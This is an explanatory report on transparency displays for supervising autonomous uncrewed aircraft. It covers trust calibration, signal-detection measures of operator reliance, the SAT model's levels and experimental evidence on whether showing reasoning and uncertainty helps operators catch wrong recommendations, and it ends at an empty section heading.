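# Autonomy transparency displays for calibrating operator trust in uncrewed aircraft

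## Supervising self-flying aircraft and measuring whether trust is calibrated

An uncrewed aircraft carries no pilot. A person on the ground steers some of these aircraft by remote control, but in a growing number, software follows the route, keeps clear of other traffic and selects a response when something goes wrong. This software is called the autonomy, whether it runs on board or at a ground station. The operator supervises it and can accept, reject or override what it does. Operators sit far from the aircraft, so they learn nearly everything about a flight from a screen. An autonomy transparency display is a screen designed to show what the autonomy is doing and why, how certain its outputs are, and what it predicts will happen next. Its designers hope it will help operators leave the autonomy alone when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

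### One supervisor, several aircraft

Companies that build these aircraft want one operator to watch several at once. Wisk, a Californian company owned by Boeing, is developing a four-passenger electric air taxi with no cockpit. Wisk (2026) announced in July that it and NASA had simulated a single ground-based supervisor managing three autonomous aircraft at the same time. They linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to a full-scale airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft flew fixed instrument-flight routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, alongside conventional traffic. The supervisors spoke with air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures.

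Brinkmann reported in *Aerospace America* that the exercise lasted four days. Some scenarios were routine. In others, a supervisor had to handle a missed approach and a landing elsewhere, or more than one emergency at once.

AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that Wisk considers one supervisor for three aircraft essential to an affordable air taxi service. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) attributes NASA's interest in the ratio to growing demand for cargo flights, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots. Wisk's ratio seems close to the limit, since Brinkmann cites NASA findings from January 2026 that more than four aircraft at a time could overwhelm one person.

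Wisk said the result substantiated the ratio's feasibility, but its announcement contains no figures. The researchers measured how quickly people responded to communications, how long tasks were delayed, the supervisors' situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next) and their workload, as rated on the NASA Task Load Index and the Bedford Workload Scale. Wisk lists no measure of trust and no count of how often a supervisor let a wrong decision by the autonomy stand or overrode a right one. The exercise therefore bears on whether one person can keep up with three aircraft, but a supervisor who answers every radio call promptly and reports a comfortable workload could still be accepting a bad diversion.

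At the drone delivery company Flytrex, one pilot supervises up to ten aircraft at the busiest times. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October 2026 MIT Technology Review profile of this pilot, "Job titles of the future: Delivery drone air traffic controller". Trevor Wischnewsky is a remote pilot in command in the Dallas area, where the drones carry parcels within a three-mile radius. He does not fly them but monitors their progress from an operations centre, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. Flytrex requires its pilots to hold a Federal Aviation Administration drone pilot's certificate and complete several weeks of training so that they can take over if necessary. They also share airspace with other companies' drones. According to a Flytrex press release in sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), nearly 10,000 Flytrex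 flights a month overlap with those of other operators.

Wischnewsky recalled bringing a drone back safely when the wind picked up suddenly, seconds after takeoff. He may have needed to intervene, but nobody knows whether the drone would have coped without him. In daily operations, an override usually removes the evidence that would show whether it was needed. This is one reason why most of what researchers know about operators' reliance on autonomy comes from simulations in which the experimenter decides beforehand when the autonomy will be wrong.

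### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

People in this field use "trust" loosely, which causes much confusion. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. An operator relies on the autonomy by accepting its recommendation or leaving it in control.

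Lee and See use a model from social psychology to separate trust from behaviour. Beliefs about the automation shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic function and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour. Someone watching ten drones may doubt one drone's landing plan but let it proceed because another drone needs attention first. That doubt would show up in a questionnaire but not in the flight log, which would record only an uninterrupted landing.

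Some researchers who study alarms distinguish "compliance", which means acting when an alarm sounds, from "reliance", which means taking no precautions while it stays silent. Reliance in the broader sense covers both.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the autonomy can do. Lee and See plot the operator's trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Trust exceeds capability above the diagonal (overtrust) and falls short of it below (undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust").

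The terms for the resulting behaviour, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. They say it is commonly caused by false alarms, which designers make more likely when they overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

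Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but an operator's behaviour does not always reflect their trust. For example, an operator who accepts a wrong recommendation because there is no time to check it has misused the autonomy without overtrusting it.

Trust can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be useless for catching errors. Suppose the autonomy's recommendations are right 75 times in 100, and the operator knows this and trusts every one of them to that degree. The operator then has no more doubt about the 25 wrong recommendations than about the 75 right ones. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the automation, or to a particular moment. A transparency display has to supply specificity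 from moment to moment. For example, it should make the operator more doubtful about the current route when the planner has left out a storm. Lee and See thought that information about a system's purpose, workings and performance could help, but they warned that making it available would not be enough to ensure appropriate trust.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

Whether reliance was appropriate depends on two facts: whether the autonomy was right, and what the operator did. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set these against each other. Their report for the US Army Research Laboratory also introduced the SAT model, which sorts the contents of a display into current plans, reasoning and projected outcomes. In simplified form their matrix looks like this:

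| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy right** | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
| **Autonomy wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection (proper override) |

The labels come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is a correct recommendation. A "false alarm" in this table means that the operator accepted bad advice, whereas in aviation the term normally means a warning without a danger.

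Chen and colleagues include a fifth outcome that the simple table omits, in which the operator notices that the autonomy is wrong and overrides it, but with a solution that is also wrong. Experiments usually rule this out by offering only two options, so that rejecting the bad one means choosing the good one. A supervisor who diverts an air taxi could choose another bad option. Chen and colleagues also count it as acceptance when an operator does not override what the autonomy is already doing. For someone supervising three aircraft that fly themselves, most acceptance will take this form. Because it leaves little trace in the data, an operator who checked the plan and agreed looks the same as one who was looking at another screen.

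Their matrix also labels each cell with a state of trust, such as "overtrust" for accepting wrong advice and "distrust" for overriding right advice. These labels are convenient shorthand, but they infer an attitude from behaviour, and Lee and See's distinction between the two is a reason not to do that.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) shows how researchers fill in the four cells. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates managed uncrewed ground, sea and air vehicles on a desktop screen. On each of 200 missions, a software aid called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles as Plan A, and the participant had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. The experimenters created its errors by making it leave out a factor such as rain or miscalculate that factor's effect. The hit rate was the share of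 correct recommendations that a participant accepted, and the correct rejection rate was the share of wrong ones that the participant turned down.

### Sensitivity and bias

An operator can get a perfect hit rate by accepting all advice, or a perfect correct rejection rate by rejecting all of it, so neither rate alone shows how well the operator tells good advice from bad. Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate this ability (sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime") from the operator's general tendency to accept advice (bias, written c).

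Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, which is one minus the correct rejection rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from a simple model of the decision. Each recommendation looks more or less sound to the operator. Right recommendations look sounder on average than wrong ones, but the impressions vary, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than a threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Placing the centres at d′/2 and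 −d′/2 gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′. Adding them leaves −2c, which is why the formula for c has a factor of minus one half. A d′ of zero means that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means that the threshold is low, so the operator leans towards accepting recommendations.

Rates of 0 and 1 need a small adjustment because their z-scores are infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations used to calculate that rate. An operator who rejected all 25 wrong recommendations would therefore get an F of 0.02 instead of 0.

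### A worked example

In an invented example, the autonomy makes 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong. With a plain display, the operator accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. H is then 60/75, or 0.80, and F is 10/25, or 0.40. Their z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29.

Now suppose the operator gets a transparent display and accepts 68 of the right recommendations and, as before, 10 of the wrong ones. H rises to 0.91 and F stays at 0.40, so sensitivity rises to about 1.57 and bias moves to about −0.53. Good decisions, counting both hits and correct rejections, increase from 75 to 83. The display is a success by most standards, but the entire gain comes from the operator accepting eight more right recommendations. The operator catches 15 errors, the same number as without the display.

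The operator became better at telling good advice from bad (higher sensitivity) but also readier to agree (a shifted threshold). Among the wrong recommendations, these two changes cancelled out, so the operator caught no more errors than before. With the new sensitivity and the old bias of −0.29, the formulas predict that the operator would have had about 64 or 65 hits and accepted only about 8 wrong recommendations.

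Tatasciore and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When the display also showed how the Recommender had reached its advice and what it projected for each plan, hit rates and d′ both rose. Correct rejection rates did not change detectably, and participants' bias towards agreeing with the advice grew. Their trust ratings also rose.

Two more invented operators show what can be missed in the numbers. The operator in the third row below has become more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right. The one in the fourth row accepts as much good advice as with the plain display but has started to catch errors.

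| Invented case | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | d′ | c | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 60 | 10 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 75 |
| Transparent display | 68 | 10 | 1.57 | −0.53 | 83 |
| More agreeable operator | 68 | 15 | 1.07 | −0.79 | 78 |
| Error-catching operator | 60 | 6 | 1.55 | −0.07 | 79 |

The agreeable operator makes more good decisions than the operator with the plain display, 78 against 75, but accepts five more wrong recommendations. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so accepting more of them increases the number of good decisions on average. The error-catching operator has almost the same d′ as the operator with the transparent display and rejects four more wrong recommendations. If rejecting good advice causes a few minutes' delay and accepting bad advice can destroy an aircraft, the error-catching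 operator, with 79 good decisions, is the better choice. Studies have to report the hit rate and the correct rejection rate separately, because a reader can't make that choice from d′ or overall accuracy alone.

### What a trust score leaves out

Trust questionnaires provide even less of the information needed. Tatasciore and colleagues had participants rate six statements from 1 to 5 after each block of 100 missions. This is a sensible way to measure overall trust in a system, but it yields one number for 100 recommendations, so it cannot show whether trust dipped on the 25 or so that were wrong.

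Calibration also depends on how well trust matches the autonomy's capability, and the questionnaire measures only trust. On Lee and See's graph, a rise in trust moves an operator who trusted too little closer to the diagonal, but moves an operator who already trusted too much further from it. Chen and colleagues said explicitly that they did not expect trust to increase with transparency. If a display reveals that the autonomy is unreliable, trust should fall, and a lower score is then evidence that the display works.

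The operator with the transparent display and the more agreeable operator both accept 68 of the 75 good recommendations, up from 60. Both might well report on a questionnaire that they trust the autonomy more than before, and their scores could be identical. They differ only in how they handle the 25 wrong recommendations, and to observe that difference, a researcher has to show them wrong recommendations. The students in the vehicle experiment saw dozens because the experimenters had planted them. A supervisor of certified air taxis may see very few, and operators tend to watch a system less closely the more reliable it has been.

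## What a transparency display shows the operator

An operator who rarely sees the autonomy fail has little chance to learn its weak points from experience. Designers of transparency displays try to show those weak points on the screen instead. Many start from the SAT model. Of the 17 transparency experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), eight based their displays on it.

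### Seeing into and seeing through

Engineers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. In the first, a remote-control link is transparent if its user forgets it is there and seems to handle the distant machine directly. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the nuclear industry, call this "seeing through" the automation. In the second sense, "seeing into" the automation, the interface makes the automation's goals, activities and inner workings visible. They prefer the older word "apparency" for this second sense, which is the one the SAT model addresses.

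The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary case. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the transition training because it assumed pilots would never have to deal with it. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought it without a cockpit display showing that it was active.

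Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that everything should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and a display that showed every automatic function would almost certainly overload its user. A sensible rule is to show the functions where a person may have to step in. A cargo drone can correct for gusts without informing anyone, but its operator may need to overrule a decision to land at a different airport.

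### The three levels and where they come from

Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a property of the interface: how well it lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They sort the information into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account and the opportunities it saw.
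- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those projections are.

The three levels correspond to those in the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. Level 1 helps the operator perceive what the agent is doing, Level 2 helps them comprehend why, and Level 3 helps them project what comes next.

Part of the display's content comes from the belief-desire-intention framework, which the computer scientists Rao and Georgeff used to describe software agents. An agent's beliefs are the information it holds about the world. Its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to. An operator who can see all three can check whether the agent has wrong information or is pursuing the wrong goal.

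The remaining component is a set of three factors that Lee and See had identified as foundations of trust in automation. Purpose is what the designers built the automation to do, process is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the task, and performance is how reliable and capable it is. Lee later proposed that displays show all three, along with their history, in a simplified form that would not overwhelm the operator. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) assigns these components to levels, with desires and intentions in Level 1, beliefs in Level 2, and purpose in both.

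Endsley's levels build on one another. A fighter pilot first sees three enemy aircraft, then works out their aim from their grouping and position, and only then can judge whether they will attack. The SAT levels describe information on a screen, and Chen and colleagues call them simply different aspects of transparency. The autonomy makes the projection, so an operator who hasn't followed the calculation can still read that the aircraft will land with enough fuel. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its predicted outcome (Level 3), but then has to trust the forecast.

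### A diversion, level by level

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is flying to airport A when thunderstorms build up ahead. The autonomy proposes landing at airport B, although airport C is closer.

At Level 1, the screen shows the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and fuel, its new goal of landing at B, and the proposed route. The operator can use this information to catch some mistakes, such as a plan to land at 18:40 when the operator has just read a notice that B's runway closes at 18:00, or a displayed position that disagrees with what air traffic control sees. But if the plan looks ordinary, the operator cannot tell from Level 1 whether the reason for it is good or bad.

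At Level 2, the screen also shows that storms cover A, that the wind at C exceeds the aircraft's crosswind limit, and that there is too little fuel to circle until the weather clears. The operator now knows why the autonomy did not choose the closer airport. Level 2 can also expose a factor that the planner missed or misjudged, such as a second line of storms between the aircraft and B. Tatasciore and colleagues planted this kind of error in their vehicle experiment.

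A missing factor is harder to spot than a wrong one, because the operator has to know what should be on the list. The autonomy can help by flagging its own gaps. Chen and colleagues describe a ground robot that accompanies soldiers, whose display uses a blue cell tower icon to show that the robot needs more information about signal strength. A diversion display could mark "no weather data for this leg" in the same way, but this works only for gaps that the software can detect.

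At Level 3, the screen shows that the aircraft should reach B with 35 minutes of fuel left (plausible range 20 to 50), against a required reserve of 30, and that the weather report used for the plan is two hours old. The proposed action looked reasonable and the reasons were sound, but the low end of the fuel range is below the reserve, and the storms may have moved. Level 3 can expose plans that work in the expected case but fail in a fairly likely one. It can also expose a faulty forecast if the operator knows enough to doubt it. For example, an operator who has just heard another pilot report strong headwinds would question the 35-minute estimate.

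Some errors would not be apparent at any of the three levels. If a fuel sensor reads too high, the displayed status, the planner's reasoning and the projected reserve will all be wrong but consistent with one another. Adding levels would make the plan look better supported without making it safer. The operator can catch such a fault only with information from another source, such as the amount of fuel loaded before takeoff.

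Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots acted as ground operators whose aircraft could not land at their planned destinations. A program called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended diversions, and the pilots had to check whether each one was valid.

### How designers draw it

Most control stations are built around a map, which suits Level 1 well. FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface that Chen and colleagues describe, draws possible routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator confirms the plan. Maps can also show some of the planner's reasoning. An operator who sees a route bend around a red circle understands at once that the planner is avoiding a threat.

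Maps are much worse at showing reasons that have no location. *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* (Kilgore and Voshell, 2014) gives the example of a planner that sends a distant vehicle to a target when others are much closer. The distant one may be faster or carry a better sensor, but on an ordinary map the choice looks like a mistake. To find the reason, the operator has to click on each vehicle and remember its speed and equipment while opening the next window. Kilgore and Voshell instead propose icons that are larger for vehicles that could arrive sooner and more solid for those whose sensors better suit the task. The best candidate then has a large, solid icon, and the operator can compare the whole fleet at a glance.

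The same method would work for the diversion. Airport C's icon would be large because the airport is close, but faint because of the crosswind. Airport B's icon would be a little smaller and fully solid.

Kilgore and Voshell use ecological interface design, an approach that engineers first applied to processes such as nuclear power generation and petrochemical refining. The name comes from a theory that animals directly see what their surroundings allow them to do, without having to reason it out. Operators cannot see the inside of an automated system this way, so designers have to make it visible. They first map the work, from the system's overall goals down to its individual components, and record how each part serves or limits the levels above it. Then they show these relationships through features that the eye takes in quickly, such as line thickness or icon size. Cha and colleagues report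 that operators diagnosed faults better with an ecological display for the petrochemical industry than with the existing one.

As an example for a single resource, Chen and colleagues describe a fuel display, proposed by Kilgore and Voshell, in which a grid of blocks represents the full tank. The operator can see the remaining margin without doing arithmetic. Each task in the plan takes up its own coloured blocks, grey blocks stand for the reserve, and a red line marks the point at which the aircraft must refuel. When the operator considers a new plan, its blocks light up in the grid, and they turn bright red if they cross the line.

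This approach is especially useful when the radio link is lost, because the operator can no longer get information from the aircraft. A typical display marks where and when the link failed, but the operator must remember what that type of aircraft does next. Some aircraft continue on their filed route for a while, some hold their heading and altitude indefinitely, and others fly directly to an emergency landing site. Kilgore and Voshell's display shows the expected path to the landing site, the aircraft's estimated progress along it, and the turn it would make if the link came back.

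Experimenters have mostly used charts to show how the autonomy weighed its reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes several. An experiment by Mercado and colleagues used a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent factors such as speed and sensor coverage. A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues used mostly text and sliding bars to show how heavily the agent weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Charts like these can help operators spot an error that a plain list of reasons would hide. If the cargo aircraft is carrying blood for a hospital and the bar for delay is the shortest on the chart, the planner included the right factors but gave delay too little weight.

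Uncertainty is harder to draw. Chen and colleagues found no clearly best method in the research, but they recommend ranges over single probabilities and graphics over numbers. People misread extreme probabilities, and the choice of scale makes this worse. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. A graphic display can widen the margins around a projected path as the uncertainty grows, or colour each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, so that an old weather report stands out.

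More graphics do not always help. In an air traffic control experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, colours and symbols showing how noisy the data were improved people's judgements, but adding projected paths did not make those judgements significantly more accurate. Chen and colleagues also doubt the value of an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trustworthiness, because operators would have to memorise too many combinations, some of them nearly identical.

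Designers also don't agree on what visual cues mean. In Kilgore and Voshell's display, a faint icon stands for a vehicle with unsuitable sensors. In Mercado's experiment, see-through wedges and vehicle icons meant that the agent was uncertain. An operator who moved from one control station to the other could easily think a faint icon meant that the agent was uncertain when it meant that the vehicle's sensors were unsuitable.

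### What the autonomy knows about the operator

The original SAT model covers information that flows from the machine to the person. A year earlier, *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) proposed a wider scheme that also includes information the machine has about the person.

Lyons, then at the US Air Force's basic research office, groups what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings into four models. The intentional model covers why people built the robot and the general rules it follows, including whether and when it might override a human instruction. The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it makes decisions, and the environment model covers its understanding of terrain, weather, threats and time pressure. Most of this has a counterpart in the SAT model. The clearest addition is the intentional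 model, which operators need more before the flight than during it.

Lyons counts training as a means of transparency alongside the display. An operator who has learned that the planner combines satellite images with ground sensor data will know to be careful when the ground sensors are down, even if the display does not show this. Lyons also warns against overinterpreting studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since understanding the robot deeply could change how people rely on it.

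The other half of the scheme concerns the operator. With the teamwork model, the robot shows which tasks it treats as its own, which it leaves to the human, and how much autonomy it currently has. In the diversion, this would tell the supervisor whether they or the aircraft will call air traffic control. With the human state model, the robot shows that it has detected the operator's workload, emotions or fatigue, and it may offer to take on more of the work. This could help someone watching three aircraft, but the autonomy would gain authority just when the operator had the least attention to spare for checking it.

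The designers of the SAT model later moved in the same direction. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues, 2018) proposes a "Dynamic SAT" model. First, it connects the three levels in loops. A new plan changes which constraints matter, which in turn changes the projections, and when events depart from the projections, the agent revises its reasoning or its plan. Second, it makes communication two-way, so the agent discloses its goals, reasoning and projections, and the human can correct any of them.

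In their example, an agent explains that its plan depends on constraints x, y and z. The operator, who has an intelligence report that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore z. Without the explanation, the operator might never have realised that an unimportant constraint was making the plan worse. For the cargo aircraft, z might be the crosswind at C. If the tower has just reported that the wind has dropped, the operator can remove that constraint and have the autonomy replan.

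If a display only informs, an operator who finds a flaw in the plan can reject it but must then come up with a better one, perhaps in a hurry. A two-way display lets the operator correct the faulty input and leave the calculation to the software, though the correction may also be wrong. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had not yet tested the two-way version when they proposed it, and nearly all the experiments they review concern information flowing from agent to human.

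### The same information at different levels

Researchers have not applied the levels consistently. Some of the inconsistency starts in the founding report, where Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They also place the fuel grid under Level 2, as part of the reasoning, although its blocks represent fuel still to be burned under the plan. Selkowitz and colleagues, in an experiment on the soldiers' robot, instead counted predicted resource use as Level 3.

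Researchers have also assigned the age of a weather report to different levels. Chen and colleagues use it to illustrate Level 3, because old data make a plan less reliable. Wright and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent recommended route changes to a convoy, and they included the time of the report in the agent's reasoning, which is Level 2. Uncertainty belongs to Level 3 in the original model and in Mercado's experiment, but Stowers and Selkowitz treated it as a separate step above Level 3.

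The table, which draws on Bhaskara's descriptions, shows what the participants in these four experiments saw as transparency increased.

| Experiment | Least transparent display | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Basic plan | Reasoning | Projection with uncertainty | None |
| Stowers | Plan and reasoning | Projected success | Uncertainty and the agent's assumptions | None |
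| Selkowitz | Status, map and resources | Reason for the action | Predicted use of resources | Uncertainty |
| Wright (convoy) | Notice of a recommended change | Reason, such as dense fog | Time of the report | None |

The most transparent display in each of the four rows shows something different. Wright's participants saw a timestamp, which Bhaskara notes may have been ambiguous to them, while Mercado's saw a projection and what was uncertain about it. If performance dropped in one experiment and rose in the other, "too much transparency" would be a poor explanation, because the two displays had little in common beyond being the most transparent in their series.

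Skraaning and colleagues found such inconsistencies within single designs, and even between interfaces from the laboratory that created the model. They argue that researchers cannot validate a model until they can verify that a display follows it, and they consider it premature to call the SAT model validated. The problem also complicates attempts to pool results. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This could mean that transparency does little, or that some displays helped and others did not.

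The model's levels are supposed to be independent, yet all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed progressively added information. When a benefit appears only after the last addition, the cause could be that item, its combination with the earlier ones, or the total amount of information. This design also does not test the display that Chen and colleagues recommend for urgent decisions, which shows the proposed action and its outcome but not the reasoning.

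This criticism applies more to the labels than to the idea behind them, because operators still use a reason, a forecast and a margin of error for different purposes. But a finding that "Level 3 helped" is hard to interpret without knowing what was on the screen, so it is safer to compare experiments by the items they displayed.

### Trust should sometimes fall

Chen and colleagues predict that with a transparency display, operators' trust will follow the autonomy's reliability. Trust would be low when the autonomy is unreliable, moderate when it is somewhat reliable and high when it is perfectly reliable.

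To test whether a transparency display improves trust calibration, researchers have to vary the autonomy's reliability. Suppose one group works with a planner that is right 95% of the time and another with one that is right 60% of the time. Both groups might report similar trust with a plain display, but a transparent one should lower trust in the weaker planner and widen the gap between the groups. An experiment that holds reliability constant and finds higher trust with a fuller display does not test this prediction, because the increase could come from either better calibration or a general liking for informative screens.

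Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that transparency can also raise trust in less reliable autonomy. If the system shows when its recommendations are uncertain, operators may come to trust its ability to detect its own limits. This is compatible with transparency lowering trust in a particular recommendation, provided that the two kinds of trust are kept separate. A supervisor who sees that the fuel range for airport B dips below the reserve should doubt the recommendation to divert there, but may trust the planner more for displaying the problem. A single trust score would not distinguish between these judgments.

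Together, though, the two ideas can explain almost any result. Trust could fall because the display revealed the system's weaknesses, or rise because operators valued being shown them. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking operators how much they trust the system after individual recommendations, including wrong ones, and by recording whether they accepted each one.

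## The case that showing reasoning and projections calibrates trust

The best-known advocates of fuller displays are Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who developed the SAT model. In the mid-2010s they tested SAT-based displays in simulations of ground robots and mixed teams of vehicles. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), an early summary of that work, reports that as the agent became more transparent, participants calibrated their trust more appropriately and the combined performance of humans and agents improved.

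### How the argument runs

The case rests on four premises:

1. Operators misjudge the autonomy because they cannot see the grounds for what it does.
2. A display can show those grounds in a form that an operator can take in.
3. Operators will look at the grounds and use them to work out when the autonomy is likely to be right.
4. Their reliance will then follow the merit of each recommendation.

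Operators can trust autonomy too little or too much. Bhaskara describes operators who trust an agent less because they cannot tell why it made a decision and begin to question its accuracy. Excessive trust becomes more likely as the autonomy improves. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Transparency is supposed to help with both problems, because operators who can see the reasons for a plan have less cause to reject it if the reasons are good and more cause to override it if they are bad. Some researchers have called this a "free lunch", because the operator would avoid some of automation's dangers without giving up its benefits.

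The third premise, and the main psychological one, is that the display gives operators an accurate mental model, a working picture of how the autonomy behaves and where it goes wrong. Bhaskara calls this the fundamental assumption behind the research and points out that researchers had hardly tested it. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, one measured situation awareness and none measured the accuracy of operators' mental models. The experimenters changed the display and recorded participants' decisions, but rarely checked what they had learned from it.

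People's own reports of how well they understand the software cannot fill this gap. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which participants performed worse when they saw more of the software's rationale, yet reported understanding it better.

### Choosing between two plans

The strongest support for the argument comes from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants defended a military base with uncrewed vehicles (UxVs) that travelled by land, air and sea. For each mission, a software agent offered two plans and recommended Plan A, and the participant chose between them. The better plan depended on the commander's intent, the surroundings and the vehicles' capabilities, such as speed and sensor coverage.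 Before each mission, participants also received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant to the choice. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block.

The least transparent display showed only the basic plan, such as searching a sector by boat. The next one added the agent's reasons for the plan, in a text box and on the wheel of weighted factors. The most transparent display also showed the agent's uncertainty, such as about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

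Bhaskara gives Mercado's hit rates and correct rejection rates for the two fuller displays, and their improvement over the basic one. The first row of the table is derived from those figures. The sensitivity and bias values in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
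| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Adding the reasons helped participants both accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Adding the uncertainty did not reliably change how often they accepted right advice, but it raised their rejection of wrong advice by another 14 percentage points. Sensitivity more than doubled from the basic display to the fullest one, and participants did not become more inclined to agree. The argument predicts this pattern. By contrast, in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display raised hit rates without a detectable change in correct rejections.

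The fuller displays produced this gain without slowing participants' decisions or increasing their workload, as measured by both questionnaire and eye movements. Participants also rated both fuller displays as more usable than the basic one.

Each block had only three wrong recommendations, so a rise from 55% to 81% means that the average participant caught about 2.4 errors instead of 1.7, a smaller improvement than the percentages may suggest. An individual's correct rejection rate for a block could only be zero, one third, two thirds or 100%, so the averages are more informative about the group than about how any one operator would behave.

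Mercado and colleagues also tested the display only with accurate supporting information, though some of its recommendations were wrong. Participants could therefore take the stated reasons as true and check whether the plan followed from them and suited the mission. On a real aircraft, a faulty sensor or an out-of-date weather report can corrupt both the plan and its explanation. The experiment shows that operators can use accurate information to catch a bad recommendation, but it doesn't test whether the display calibrates trust when that information is wrong.

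Trust also rose, but only for some stages of the agent's work, which Mercado's questionnaire measured separately. Participants trusted the agent's suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but trusted its analysis of information about equally with all three displays. The researchers had expected trust in the analysis to stay level because the supporting information was always correct. Because the agent's reliability did not vary, the evidence for calibration is participants' better choices, not their higher trust.

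### What projections and uncertainty added

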